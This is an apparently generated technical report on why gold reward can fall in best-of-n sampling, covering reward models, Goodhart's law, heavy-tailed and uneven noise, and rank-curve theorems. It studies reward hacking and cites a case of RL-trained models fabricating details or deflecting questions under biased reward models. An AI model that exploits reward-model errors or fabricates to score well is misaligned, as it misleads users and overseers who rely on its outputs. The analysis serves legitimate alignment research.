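# Random noise or systematic bias: why gold reward falls in best-of-n sampling

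## Best-of-n sampling and the two explanations for falling quality

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model, called the base policy, without changing it. A developer draws n responses to the same prompt, scores each with a second model, the reward model, and returns the response with the highest score. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the responses vary in quality. With n = 1, the user gets an ordinary response from the base policy.

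If the reward model measured quality perfectly, drawing more responses could not make the average result worse. But reward models make errors, and in some experiments the quality of the returned answer rises with n and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps climbing. There are two main explanations. One is that the errors are random, so drawing more responses turns up more that score too high by chance. The other is that the reward model consistently overrates some kind of response, such as long ones, and drawing more responses turns up more of that kind.

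### Where the scores come from

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one answer on a scale, so developers collect comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to a prompt and marks the one they prefer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers build the reward model from these comparisons. They add a small output layer to a language model so that it turns a prompt and response into a single number, then train it to give the preferred response in each pair the higher number.

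Reward models are usually trained with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula that converts two scores into the probability that one beats the other. If the preferred response scores r₁ and the other r₂, the predicted probability of that preference is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁−r₂)). A lead of zero gives 50%, a lead of one point 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five points to every score would change nothing, and a score of zero has no special meaning.

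Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, give a real example of a preference pair. Asked who the South African president is, one language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. It names a different person, but it is also longer, more polite and more cautious, and the label doesn't record which of these differences led to the preference. The reward model has to learn that from many such pairs. If the better answers in the data are usually longer, a rule that rewards length will fit the labels fairly well.

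Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the reward model's scores, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?*, and only the very top of that order. At n = 64, the returned response comes from the top 1% of the base policy's responses, as ranked by the reward model, nearly half the time. Developers usually grade reward models by how often they agree with annotators over a whole set of pairs, and a defect confined to the top 1% barely changes that average.

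### Proxy reward and gold reward

Best-of-n sampling selects the response with the highest proxy reward. The selected response's proxy reward rises with n even if quality falls, so it can't show whether selection improved quality. Experiments therefore need a second, more trusted score, called the gold reward.

Human judgement is the obvious source of gold reward, but it is expensive because measuring small differences at many points along a curve takes a very large number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for pairs of responses, then used the large model to score the responses that the smaller ones selected. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling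 laws for reward optimization*, are among those who have used the same design at a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For mathematics problems and similar tasks, the gold reward can simply be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, as in the work of Gui and colleagues.

A gold reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. A fall in such a gold score shows that two reward models disagree about the top-ranked answers. Concluding that a human reader would like those answers less requires a further assumption.

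### Four answers to one question

Suppose someone asks why bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator than on the counter. (The short explanation is that starch in bread recrystallises faster in the cold.) The base policy produces four responses. The scores below are invented. Both kinds of reward are on the same scale, where zero is the average of the four responses.

| Response | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Error |
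|---|---|---|---|
| A: one correct sentence about starch | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| B: a correct paragraph, with advice to freeze the loaf | 0.6 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| C: a long, confident answer under headings, which blames dry air | 1.2 | −0.2 | +1.4 |
| D: a denial that it happens at all | −1.7 | −1.5 | −0.2 |

Best-of-4 returns C, although B is the best answer and C is slightly worse than the average of the four. C wins because its error, shown in the last column as proxy reward minus gold reward, is large and positive.

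For smaller values of n, we can use the same table and average the winning response's reward over every subset of size n. With one response, the average gold reward is 0. With two, there are six possible pairs; C wins three of them, B two and A one, for an average of 0.37. With three, the average drops to 0.13, because C is in three of the four subsets and wins all three. With all four responses, it is −0.2. Over the same values of n, the average proxy reward rises from 0 to 0.78, 1.05 and then 1.2.

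Those numbers show two separate problems that discussions of best-of-n often conflate. At n = 2, the proxy reward is 0.78 but the gold reward is only 0.37. Despite this shortfall, the user is still better off than with a single response. From n = 2 to n = 4, the gold reward itself declines, so the extra responses do harm. Almost any imperfect measure will produce a shortfall, but this downturn needs more explanation.

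### Noise and bias

Perhaps C was overrated because its wording happened to suit the reward model, and an equally long and confident answer to another question would score too low. Or perhaps the reward model generally scores long and confident answers too high. One prompt isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, so we have to compare scores over many responses.

Random noise here means error in the reward model's score that is statistically independent of the gold reward across the responses to a prompt, so a response's quality doesn't help predict how far the reward model has misjudged it. Systematic bias is error that varies with an identifiable feature of the response, such as its length.

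A standard trained reward model is a fixed but very complicated function of the text. It gives the same response the same score every time, but its errors can look random from one response to the next, as the digits of pi do. "Noise" here refers to these errors, and drawing the same response twice won't average them out. (Language models prompted to act as judges can vary from run to run, and Lambert mentions a common setting that reduces this.)

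A reward model can misjudge responses even when its training labels contain no noise. Label noise arises when annotators disagree, get tired or misread, which makes some labels wrong. Gao and colleagues avoided it by always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, yet the proxies trained on those labels still misjudged responses. Aouad and colleagues ran one version with clean labels like these and another with labels drawn at random, where the better response was more likely to be marked as preferred the larger its lead in gold score.

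Reward models also differ between training runs. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compares ten reward models trained on the same data with the same frozen base model. The variance of the ten scores for a single response averaged above 4 on each of four test sets, a standard deviation of about two points, and constant offsets between the models could not account for all of it. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) shows that such disagreement can change which response is selected. Its 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on data like their training data, yet two models that started from different pretraining runs chose different best-of-16 responses more than half the time. Comparisons like these reveal only the part of the error that changes from run to run, so they would miss a tendency to overrate long answers if all 25 models shared it.

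*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of bias. It compares reward models matched for accuracy, one of which gave higher scores to confident specifics and the other to displays of diligence. Neither bias has anything to do with checking facts. The researchers then trained language models against these reward models by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself instead of choosing among its outputs. Depending on the reward model, the trained model either invented details about things that don't exist, in 97% to 100% of probes, or deflected factual questions, in 67% to 98%. Best-of-n can't teach a model new habits, since it can only return what the base policy already writes, but the case shows that reward models matched for accuracy can still err in different directions.

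The two definitions overlap. Suppose a reward model gives longer responses higher scores, and on some prompt length is unrelated to quality. The error is a bias because it follows a feature, but it acts as noise in selection because it is independent of the gold reward. How much harm a bias does depends on how its feature correlates with quality among the responses likely to be selected.

### Measuring how hard selection pushes

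Experiments often plot gold reward against KL divergence instead of n. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here how far the distribution of returned responses has moved from the base policy. The standard formula for best-of-n is

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

which comes to 1.40 at n = 10, 3.62 at n = 100 and 5.91 at n = 1,000.

The formula for KL divergence can be derived by ranking the base policy's responses to a prompt by proxy reward. If u is the fraction of responses that score below a given response, then u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for a single draw and has density nu^(n−1) for the best of n draws. This density is also the ratio of a response's probability under best-of-n sampling to its probability under the base policy. A response at the top becomes n times as likely, while at n = 10 a response at the median becomes about fifty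 times less likely. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses that best-of-n sampling returns, which equals ln n plus (n−1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n.

The formula doesn't depend on the reward model, so every proxy can be plotted on the same horizontal axis. It assumes that the n responses are all different. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the true divergence. For example, if the base policy can give just two answers, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, however large n becomes. The formula is close for long free-form responses, where an exact repeat is very unlikely.

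The logarithm compresses the axis, so each tenfold increase in n adds only a little over two units. A gentle downturn between 4 and 6 on such a plot therefore spans roughly 150 to more than 1,000 responses per prompt.

### Goodhart's law and the puzzle

The general phenomenon has a name from economics. Charles Goodhart, writing in 1975 about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The popular version is later and blunter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, which Garrabrant had first proposed in 2017:

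- Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall that arises because selecting on a noisy measure also selects for its noise.
- Extremal Goodhart is failure because the relation between measure and goal changes at extreme values of the measure.
- Causal Goodhart is failure because a feature goes along with the goal without producing it, so that more of the feature does not bring more of the goal.
- Adversarial Goodhart is failure because an agent with different goals exploits the measure.

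The usual model of noise does not predict a downturn, although the choice of C over B looks at first like a case of the regressional type. In that model, the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed. A higher proxy reward then always means a higher gold reward on average, though the gold reward rises by less than the proxy reward does. As n grows, the average gold reward therefore keeps rising, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

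In some experiments, including those of Gao and colleagues, the gold reward nevertheless falls as n grows. Gao and colleagues inferred that either the noise violates the assumptions of the model or something other than regressional Goodhart is causing the fall. Both explanations are possible. Gui and colleagues show mathematically that random error can lower the gold reward if very large errors are common enough, or if the reward model's scores are most erratic for bad responses. A bias can also lower it if responses with the most of the favoured feature are worse than those with a moderate amount.

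## Why ordinary random noise slows the gain but does not reverse it

In the usual model of regressional Goodhart, the proxy reward S is the gold reward G plus independent noise Z, and G and Z are each normally distributed across the base policy's responses to a prompt. This model lets us calculate the average gold reward for any n.

### What a high score is worth

Start with all the responses that have the same proxy reward, s. Gao and colleagues give their average gold reward:

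E[G | S = s] = E[G] + (s − E[G] − E[Z]) × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z))

E stands for an average and Var for a variance, the square of the standard deviation. If both averages are zero, the formula multiplies the score by a fraction. When the gold reward and the error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so responses that score 4 have an average gold reward of 2, and the other 2 points come from error. If the error has nine times the variance of the gold reward, the fraction is a tenth, and responses with the same score have an average gold reward of only 0.4.

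In the proof, G and S are jointly normal, so the average of G given S follows a straight line whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of S. Because Z is independent of G, that covariance is Var(G), and the slope is Var(G)/Var(S). Gao and colleagues also prove an approximate version for error that isn't normal but always stays within a small distance of its average. Both versions require the gold reward to be normal.

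The fraction stays above zero however large the noise is, so the line slopes upward. An extra response changes the outcome only if it outscores the current winner, and in this model a higher score always means a higher gold reward on average. Drawing more responses therefore can't lower the average gold reward.

### From one response to ten thousand

To get actual numbers, we need the average of the highest score among n responses. For n draws from a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1), call this m(n). It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The proxy reward has a standard deviation of √(Var(G) + Var(Z)), so the winner's average score is m(n) times that. Multiplying by the fraction from the previous formula gives

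average gold reward at n = m(n) × Var(G) / √(Var(G) + Var(Z))

The table shows the results when both variances are 1. The last column is what a reward model with no error would achieve.

| n | Winner's proxy reward | Winner's gold reward | Gold reward with no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

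The gold reward never falls as n grows, although the steadily widening gap between it and the proxy reward can look like the start of a failure on a chart. Selecting with the noisy score gives 71% of the gain that a perfect score would give, at every n. The noisy reward model needs about 42 responses to match what a perfect one gets from 10.

The gains shrink as n grows. The first tenfold increase in n adds 1.09 to the gold reward, and the next three add 0.69, 0.52 and 0.43. For large n, m(n) grows roughly like √(2 ln n), which has no upper limit but rises so slowly that a plot over a modest range of n can look flat.

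Most of this flattening occurs because very good responses are rare, so finding a slightly better one takes many more draws. Error is not the main cause, since the last column flattens in the same way. Aouad and colleagues prove that if the gold reward is normal with standard deviation σ, no selection method with a KL divergence of K from the base policy can raise the average gold reward by more than σ√(2K). At n = 1,000, where the KL divergence is 5.91, this limit is 3.44 standard deviations, and a perfect reward model reaches 3.24.

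The training data set a second limit in their model. With M comparisons to learn from, the gain can't exceed σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. This is because the data carry no information about a response that appears in no comparison, so choosing one yields only the average reward. A shortage of data can therefore make the curve completely flat as selection increases, but the limit does not imply a fall. Aouad and colleagues found that a curve of this form fitted their measured gold rewards with an R² of 97% to 99%. They liken reward optimisation to picking from a series of independent normal draws with noisy feedback.

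The normal model also predicts that gold reward rises almost in a straight line with d, the square root of the KL divergence. In the worked example, gold reward divided by d is 0.92 at n = 10, 0.93 at n = 100 and 0.94 at n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n results with the formula d(α − βd). They interpret the gap between α and the steeper slope of the proxy reward as the amount of regressional Goodhart. Normal noise accounts for that gap, but it leaves β at about zero. They measured a positive β, which bends the gold curve down and eventually makes it fall.

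### When noise does impose a ceiling

The average gold reward has a ceiling under some conditions, most obviously when the gold reward itself has a maximum, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With normal noise, the share of correct answers keeps climbing towards 100%, but Gui and colleagues show that the share of wrong answers shrinks more slowly than any power of n.

The ceiling can also be lower than the best possible reward. This happens with Laplace noise, which makes large errors more common than normal noise does. Suppose half of the base policy's answers are correct, and the proxy reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus noise. An answer that scores 2.5 has an error of 1.5 if it is correct and 2.5 if it is wrong. Under normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, the smaller error is 7.4 times as likely, so the answer is correct with probability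 88%. At a score of 4.5, the smaller error is 55 times as likely, and the probability is 98%.

Under Laplace noise with a scale of 1, an error that is one point smaller is always 2.7 times as likely, however large both errors are. An answer therefore has the same 73% chance of being correct whether it scores 2.5, 4.5 or 45. Once the winner's score is reliably above 1, further draws do not improve accuracy. Best-of-n accuracy is within 1.5 percentage points of its 73% ceiling by n = 10.

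Laplace noise limits the average gold reward even if the gold reward itself has no maximum. If we replace the normal noise in the table above with Laplace noise of the same variance, the average never exceeds 1.41. A plateau in an experiment is therefore compatible with random error, and only a fall in gold reward would rule out the kinds of noise considered so far.

### The rank curve

These calculations depend on particular bell curves. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) sets out a more general method, which Gui and colleagues developed further. The method replaces each score with its rank u, the fraction of the base policy's responses that score lower. The rank curve Q(u) is the average gold reward of the responses at rank u.

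The winner's rank has density n u^(n−1), as in the derivation of the KL formula, so

average gold reward at n = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n u^(n−1) du

As n grows, the weight n u^(n−1) moves towards the top ranks, while Q does not change. In the worked example with equal variances, Q is 0 at the median, 0.91 at the 90th percentile, 1.64 at the 99th and 2.19 at the 99.9th. The last three values are close to the average gold rewards for 10, 100 and 1,000 responses.

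The formula also gives the effect of one more response. A new response changes the gold reward only if it replaces the winner, and the change is then the difference in Q between the old winner's rank and the new one's. A rank u lies between the two with probability u^n (1 − u), because all n earlier responses must rank below u and the new one above it. The average gold reward therefore changes by the sum of all the small rises and falls in Q, each multiplied by this probability. Since probabilities are never negative, an extra response can lower the average only if Q falls somewhere.

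In the bread example, the gold rewards from lowest to highest proxy reward are −1.5 (D), 0.6 (A), 1.1 (B) and −0.2 (C), so the rank curve rises twice and then drops by 1.3. Going from two responses to three, the rise of 0.5 from A to B has a weight of 1/6 and the drop from B to C has a weight of 1/4. The rise of 2.1 from D to A has no weight, because D has the lowest proxy reward and is never selected over another response. The expected gold reward therefore falls by 0.24, which matches the fall from 0.37 to 0.13 calculated earlier.

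Gui and colleagues prove the stronger result that the curve of gold reward against n never changes direction more often than the rank curve Q. Selection can smooth out a dip in Q but can't introduce one. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the gold reward either rises and then falls as n grows or falls from the start, so once an extra response stops helping, no later one will help. If Q is still falling at the highest ranks, the gold reward must eventually fall too.

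### How far up the ranking n responses reach

The smaller the faulty part of the ranking, the larger n usually has to be before that fall appears. The winner of n responses typically comes from about the top 1/n of the ranks, so a fault confined to a smaller fraction rarely matters. Suppose we change Q only in the top 0.1%, and the gold reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. This can change the average gold reward by at most 1 percentage point at n = 10, but by up to 63 points at n = 1,000. So even if the gold reward rises all the way to n = 100, it may not keep rising to n = 10,000.

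Averaging over many prompts, as experiments do, cannot by itself cause a downturn. If the expected gold reward rises with n on every prompt, the average rises too, even if the reward model is far noisier on some prompts than on others. Averaging can complicate the curve's shape, though. If gold reward peaks at a small n on easy prompts and at a larger n on hard ones, the combined curve may have several turns. Ranks also have to be computed within each prompt, because best-of-n sampling only compares answers to the same prompt.

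The word "expected" matters because the gold reward from a single run can vary widely. Gao and colleagues give the example of the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 responses, a small reward model chose "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With 100, it chose a description of a tornado, at −0.34, and with 30,000, a description of a pothole, at 0.55. Normal noise can produce jumps like these, but it can't make the average over many prompts and draws fall as the number of responses grows.

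### The possible shapes

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways the gold reward can change as n grows, depending on the slope of the rank curve Q at its two ends. If Q rises at both ends, the gold reward keeps improving. If Q rises at the bottom and falls at the top, the gold reward rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking. If that fall in Q begins very low in the ranks, the gold reward peaks at n = 1 and only the decline is visible. If Q falls at the bottom and rises at the top, the gold reward gets worse before it recovers. If Q falls at both ends, the gold reward falls from the start. Their theorem therefore allows steady improvement, although they call reward hacking "inevitable" for a broad class of methods.

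They also state that any bounded gold reward can turn at most once, which is too strong. Suppose the bottom half of the ranks are wrong answers, the next 49% are right, the ranks from the 99th percentile to the 99.99th are wrong, and the top 0.01% are right. The share of winners that are correct starts at 49%, reaches 93% at n = 6, drops to 6% at n = 500 and rises to 63% at n = 10,000. Gui and colleagues' version covers this case because it allows as many turns as the rank curve has. The four shapes are a complete list only if the rank curve turns no more than once.

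### Which kinds of noise keep the rank curve rising

For any two levels of gold reward, a response at the higher level needs a smaller error to reach a given score s. As s increases, the odds that a response with that score is at the higher level rather than the lower one grow under normal noise and eventually stay constant under Laplace noise. Because the odds don't shrink in either case, responses with higher scores have at least as much gold reward on average.

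Gui and colleagues prove that this holds for every pair of levels exactly when the noise is log-concave, meaning the logarithm of its density never curves upward. Normal and Laplace noise are both log-concave, since the logarithm is an upside-down parabola for normal noise and two straight lines meeting at a peak for Laplace noise. Under log-concave noise, the rank curve never falls, whatever the distribution of the gold reward. This remains true if we measure quality on any other scale that keeps the responses in the same order. For any noise that isn't log-concave, such as heavy-tailed noise, some gold reward with just two levels makes the rank curve fall somewhere.

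Light tails alone do not guarantee that the rank curve rises everywhere. Suppose the gold reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the reward model adds or subtracts exactly 3 points at random. Responses that score −0.5 have an average gold reward of 2.2, because most of them are excellent responses that lost 3 points. Responses that score +0.5 average −2.2, because most of them are terrible responses that gained 3 points. The rank curve therefore drops steeply between these two scores. But scores in this range are rare and sit in the middle of the ranking, so selection smooths out the drop and the gold reward still rises with n.

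Gui and colleagues ran simulations that agree with the theory. They set the correlation between proxy and gold reward at six values from 0.5 to 0.95 and generated 20,000 sets of 512 candidates for each. With a bounded gold reward and normal noise, the gold reward rose all the way to n = 512 at every correlation. With Laplace noise, it levelled off, and none of its dips was large enough to count as a downturn.

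### Pairwise accuracy and regret

If error were only normal noise, a developer could predict the whole gold curve from the reward model's pairwise accuracy, which is how often it puts two responses in the same order as the gold reward does. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) derives the connection. Accuracy depends only on the relative sizes of Var(G) and Var(Z), and so does the ratio of the winner's gold reward to its proxy reward, which is Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z)). Each level of accuracy therefore corresponds to a single ratio.

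They computed the relationship numerically, but a standard result about correlated normal variables gives it exactly. If ρ is the square root of that ratio, which is also the correlation between proxy and gold reward, then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Wen and colleagues also measured regret, the gold reward lost by selecting with the proxy instead of the gold reward. They expressed it in terms of the share of the attainable gain that the proxy achieves. In the noise-only model, this share equals ρ at every n.

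| Pairwise accuracy | Gold reward ÷ proxy reward | Share of attainable gain |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.21 | 45% |
| 75% | 0.50 | 71% |
| 85% | 0.79 | 89% |
| 95% | 0.98 | 99% |

The example with equal variances is the 75% row. The model predicts that two reward models with the same accuracy will produce the same gold curve, which will not fall.

To test this, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each model in turn as the gold reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs, and ran best-of-n sampling with up to 1,280 responses to each of 2,733 prompts. Accuracy helped predict the share of the gain achieved, with a rank correlation of 0.75. But proxies of similar accuracy could differ considerably in regret, and some pairs were far from the predicted curve of accuracy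 against the gold-to-proxy ratio.

They measured accuracy on benchmark responses written by other language models, which might explain the scatter, but the correlation was no better, at 0.64, when they used the base policy's own responses. The gold curves barely fell as n grew when the gold reward model was trained on unflipped labels, but they declined noticeably for nearly all the proxies when it was trained on labels with 15% flipped.

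Wen and colleagues suggest that forms of Goodhart's law other than the regressional one caused the declines. Their results are evidence against normal noise that is independent of quality, but the prediction also fails if the noise is heavy-tailed or larger for some responses than for others, so the results don't show that bias was the cause. The proxies may not be at fault either, since changing only which of the ten models served as gold turned nearly flat curves into falling ones.

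## When random error alone can lower gold reward

Normal and Laplace noise can't make gold reward fall as n grows, but some other kinds of random error can. Independent heavy-tailed noise can erase all the gains from selection. Error that averages zero at every level of quality, but varies more at some levels than at others, can even leave the user worse off than with a single response.

### Why extreme scores stop being informative

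Suppose again that half of the base policy's answers are correct, and that the proxy reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus noise. The noise now follows a Student-t distribution, which looks like a normal distribution near the centre but has heavy tails. The chance of an error larger than x shrinks only in proportion to 1/x^ν, so a smaller ν means heavier tails. With ν = 3 and a scale of 1, an answer that scores 2.5 has a 76% probability of being correct. At a score of 4.5, the probability is 70%, compared with 98% under normal noise. At a score of 45, it is 52%, close to the base policy's 50%.

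An answer that scores 45 has an error of 44 if it is correct and 45 if it is wrong. Under Student-t noise, those two errors are almost equally likely, so the score is almost no help in telling whether the answer is correct. Gui and colleagues show that for a bounded gold reward, the outcome depends on how steeply the logarithm of the noise's density falls at very large errors. If the slope gets steeper without limit, as with normal noise, the highest-scoring responses are the best ones. If it settles at a constant, as with Laplace noise, the gold reward levels off. If it shrinks to zero, as with Student-t noise, the average gold reward of the highest-scoring responses falls back to the base policy's average.

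Accuracy in the example therefore rises at first, then falls back towards 50% as the winning scores become more extreme. It can't go below 50% because the noise is independent of quality. Correct and wrong answers have the same distribution of errors, but a correct answer starts a point higher, so it is always at least as likely to beat the same competitors. The same argument applies to any gold reward and any n, so independent noise can remove the benefit of the extra responses but can't make best-of-n worse on average than drawing one response at random.

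### The theorems on heavy-tailed error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version that also covers gold rewards with no maximum. The proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent error, and three conditions must hold:

- The gold reward has a finite average.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. When two independent errors have a very large sum, this is almost always because one of them is very large. Formally, the chance that the sum exceeds x, divided by the chance that a single error does, approaches 2 as x grows.
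- The gold reward has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. For some power p above 1, t^p times the chance that the gold reward exceeds t, divided by the chance that the error does, approaches zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, the average gold reward of responses that score above a threshold returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. A normally distributed gold reward with Student-t error meets all three conditions if ν is finite. Without the third condition, very high scores might come from excellent responses instead of large errors.

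The theorem is about thresholds, but it also applies to best-of-n sampling. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random response from among those that score higher, so the runner-up's score acts as a threshold, and it rises with n. Kwa and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic Goodhart, which slightly overstates it, since the user gets a response of ordinary quality.

A companion theorem covers light-tailed errors, for which the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of one above t, approaches zero as t grows. If the gold reward has a finite average but no upper limit, its average then grows without limit as the threshold rises. Normal noise meets the tail condition. Laplace noise doesn't, because the ratio stays constant, which is consistent with the ceiling it puts on gold reward.

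Kwa and colleagues' other four theorems are about training a model under a penalty on KL divergence. If the base policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an enormous average proxy reward and a KL divergence close to zero. This policy nearly always behaves like the base policy but very occasionally produces a response with an extremely high proxy reward. With light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in average proxy reward. If error and gold reward are both light-tailed and independent, and gold reward has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises gold reward without limit. Best-of-n sampling can't produce the near-zero-KL policy, because its KL divergence depends only on n for long free-form responses.

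### How many responses it takes

Heavy-tailed noise can lower gold reward at small n. In the example with half the answers correct, Gui and colleagues calculated that the best n was 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3, and between 22 and 24 for ν = 5. Tripling the scale of the noise hardly changed the best n, but it lowered the peak gold reward.

Gui and colleagues also ran their simulations with Student-t noise, and found a downturn in gold reward at all six correlations between proxy and gold reward when ν was 2.5, 3, 4 or 6. At ν = 10 the results were mixed, and at ν = 30 gold reward rose all the way to n = 512.

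The theory nevertheless predicts that gold reward eventually falls at ν = 30. For large n, the gain over the base policy's average shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν). At n = 512 this factor is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but still 0.81 for ν = 30, so the downturn lies beyond the range of the simulation. Student-t noise with ν = 30 is hard to tell from normal noise by inspecting a sample.

Even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors eventually brings the gold reward back to the base policy's average. Suppose the noise is normal for all but one response in a million, which gets a heavy-tailed error. At n = 1,000, these rare errors can change accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. As n grows without limit, accuracy would approach 100% with normal noise alone, but with the rare errors it returns to 50%. No experiment can rule out such a fall at a larger n than it tested. But the possibility of a fall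 at very large n doesn't explain one observed at n = 100.

### Error that varies more for worse responses

The noise in these examples has the same distribution for good and bad responses. Suppose instead that correct answers have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.3. Both distributions are normal, so neither has heavy tails, and the average error is zero for both kinds of answer. If half of all answers are correct, an answer that scores 2.5 has a 73% probability of being correct. The probability falls to 53% at a score of 4.5 and 17% at a score of 6.

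The table compares the accuracy of best-of-n in this case with the Student-t example.

| n | Student-t noise, ν = 3 | Normal noise, more variable for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 11 | 73% | 71% |
| 100 | 66% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 54% | 43% |

The two columns are close up to n = 1,000, so we might not be able to tell from a curve measured over that range which kind of error produced it. Beyond that, accuracy stays above 50% with Student-t noise but falls towards zero with the unequal noise.

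Gui and colleagues prove the general result, which they call "scale beats shift". They assume that the gold reward r is bounded and that the error is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation σ that depends on r and is largest at a single value of r. As n grows, the average gold reward approaches that value. If the worst responses have the noisiest scores, best-of-n ends up returning them.

This follows from the logarithm of the probability density of a score s, which is −(s − r)²/(2σ²) plus a term that doesn't depend on s. Expanding the square gives −s²/(2σ²) + sr/σ² − r²/(2σ²). When s is very large, the s² term dominates, and it depends on the spread σ but not on the quality r. The largest term containing r is sr/σ², which grows only in proportion to s. If all responses have the same σ, they also have the same s² term, so quality decides the outcome, as in the usual model.

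In a simulation with gold rewards spread evenly from −1.73 to 1.73, Gui and colleagues made the noise about seven times as large for the worst responses as for the best. Gold reward peaked and then fell in four of the six settings. The largest fall was 1.94 points, which left gold reward below the average for a random response. In one of those four settings, the simulated reward model still ranked 83% of pairs correctly. When the best responses had the noisiest scores instead, gold reward was highest at n = 512 in all six settings.

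Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the noise affects only middling responses. The gold reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses with a gold reward between −1 and 1 get normal noise with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored exactly. Responses that score 4 then have an average gold reward of only about 0.3, compared with 0.8 if every response gets the same noise, even though fewer responses are noisy. Excellent responses no longer get errors that raise their scores, so nearly all the high scores belong to middling responses that do.

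They state that the average gold reward goes to 0 as the threshold rises, but the correct limit is 1. The noise among the middling responses is normally distributed, so extreme scores still favour the best of them. Their conclusion holds even so, because the average would have grown without limit if the noise had been equal for every response. An average error of zero at every level of quality therefore does not guarantee that selection keeps working.

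### A formula for the turning point

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n on tasks with checkable answers as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. At small n, accuracy improves if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. At large n, accuracy depends on whether the scores of correct or wrong answers have the heavier upper tail. With normally distributed scores, accuracy rises and then falls if correct answers have the higher average but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation.

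The highest of n normal scores is roughly the average plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. Yano and colleagues set the two maxima equal and solved for n:

n* = exp( (gap in means)² / (2 × (gap in standard deviations)²) )

The example in the table has a gap in means of 1 and a gap in standard deviations of 0.3, so the exponent is 1/(2 × 0.09) = 5.56 and n* is about 259. The value of n* is extremely sensitive to the gap in standard deviations. With a gap of 0.5, n* is about 7, and with a gap of 0.2 it is about 268,000.

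Yano and colleagues describe n* as the scale at which wrong answers catch up, not the exact best n. They report good agreement between n* and the best n in their simulations, but the agreement is poor in the example here. Accuracy peaks at around n = 15, well below n* = 259, and falls from 71% to 64% by n = 259. Wrong answers are selected half the time only once n is well over 3,000, because √(2 ln n) overstates the maximum of a few hundred normal scores. The formula shows which quantities matter, but a developer who used it to choose n could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

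### Whether unequal spread counts as noise

This report defines random noise as statistically independent of the gold reward, so error that varies more for wrong answers isn't random noise. It isn't obviously a systematic bias either, because the reward model overrates wrong answers no more than it underrates them, and there may be no identifiable feature that predicts which ones it will overrate. If there is no such feature, the error can reasonably be called random, and random error has made best-of-n worse than a random draw.

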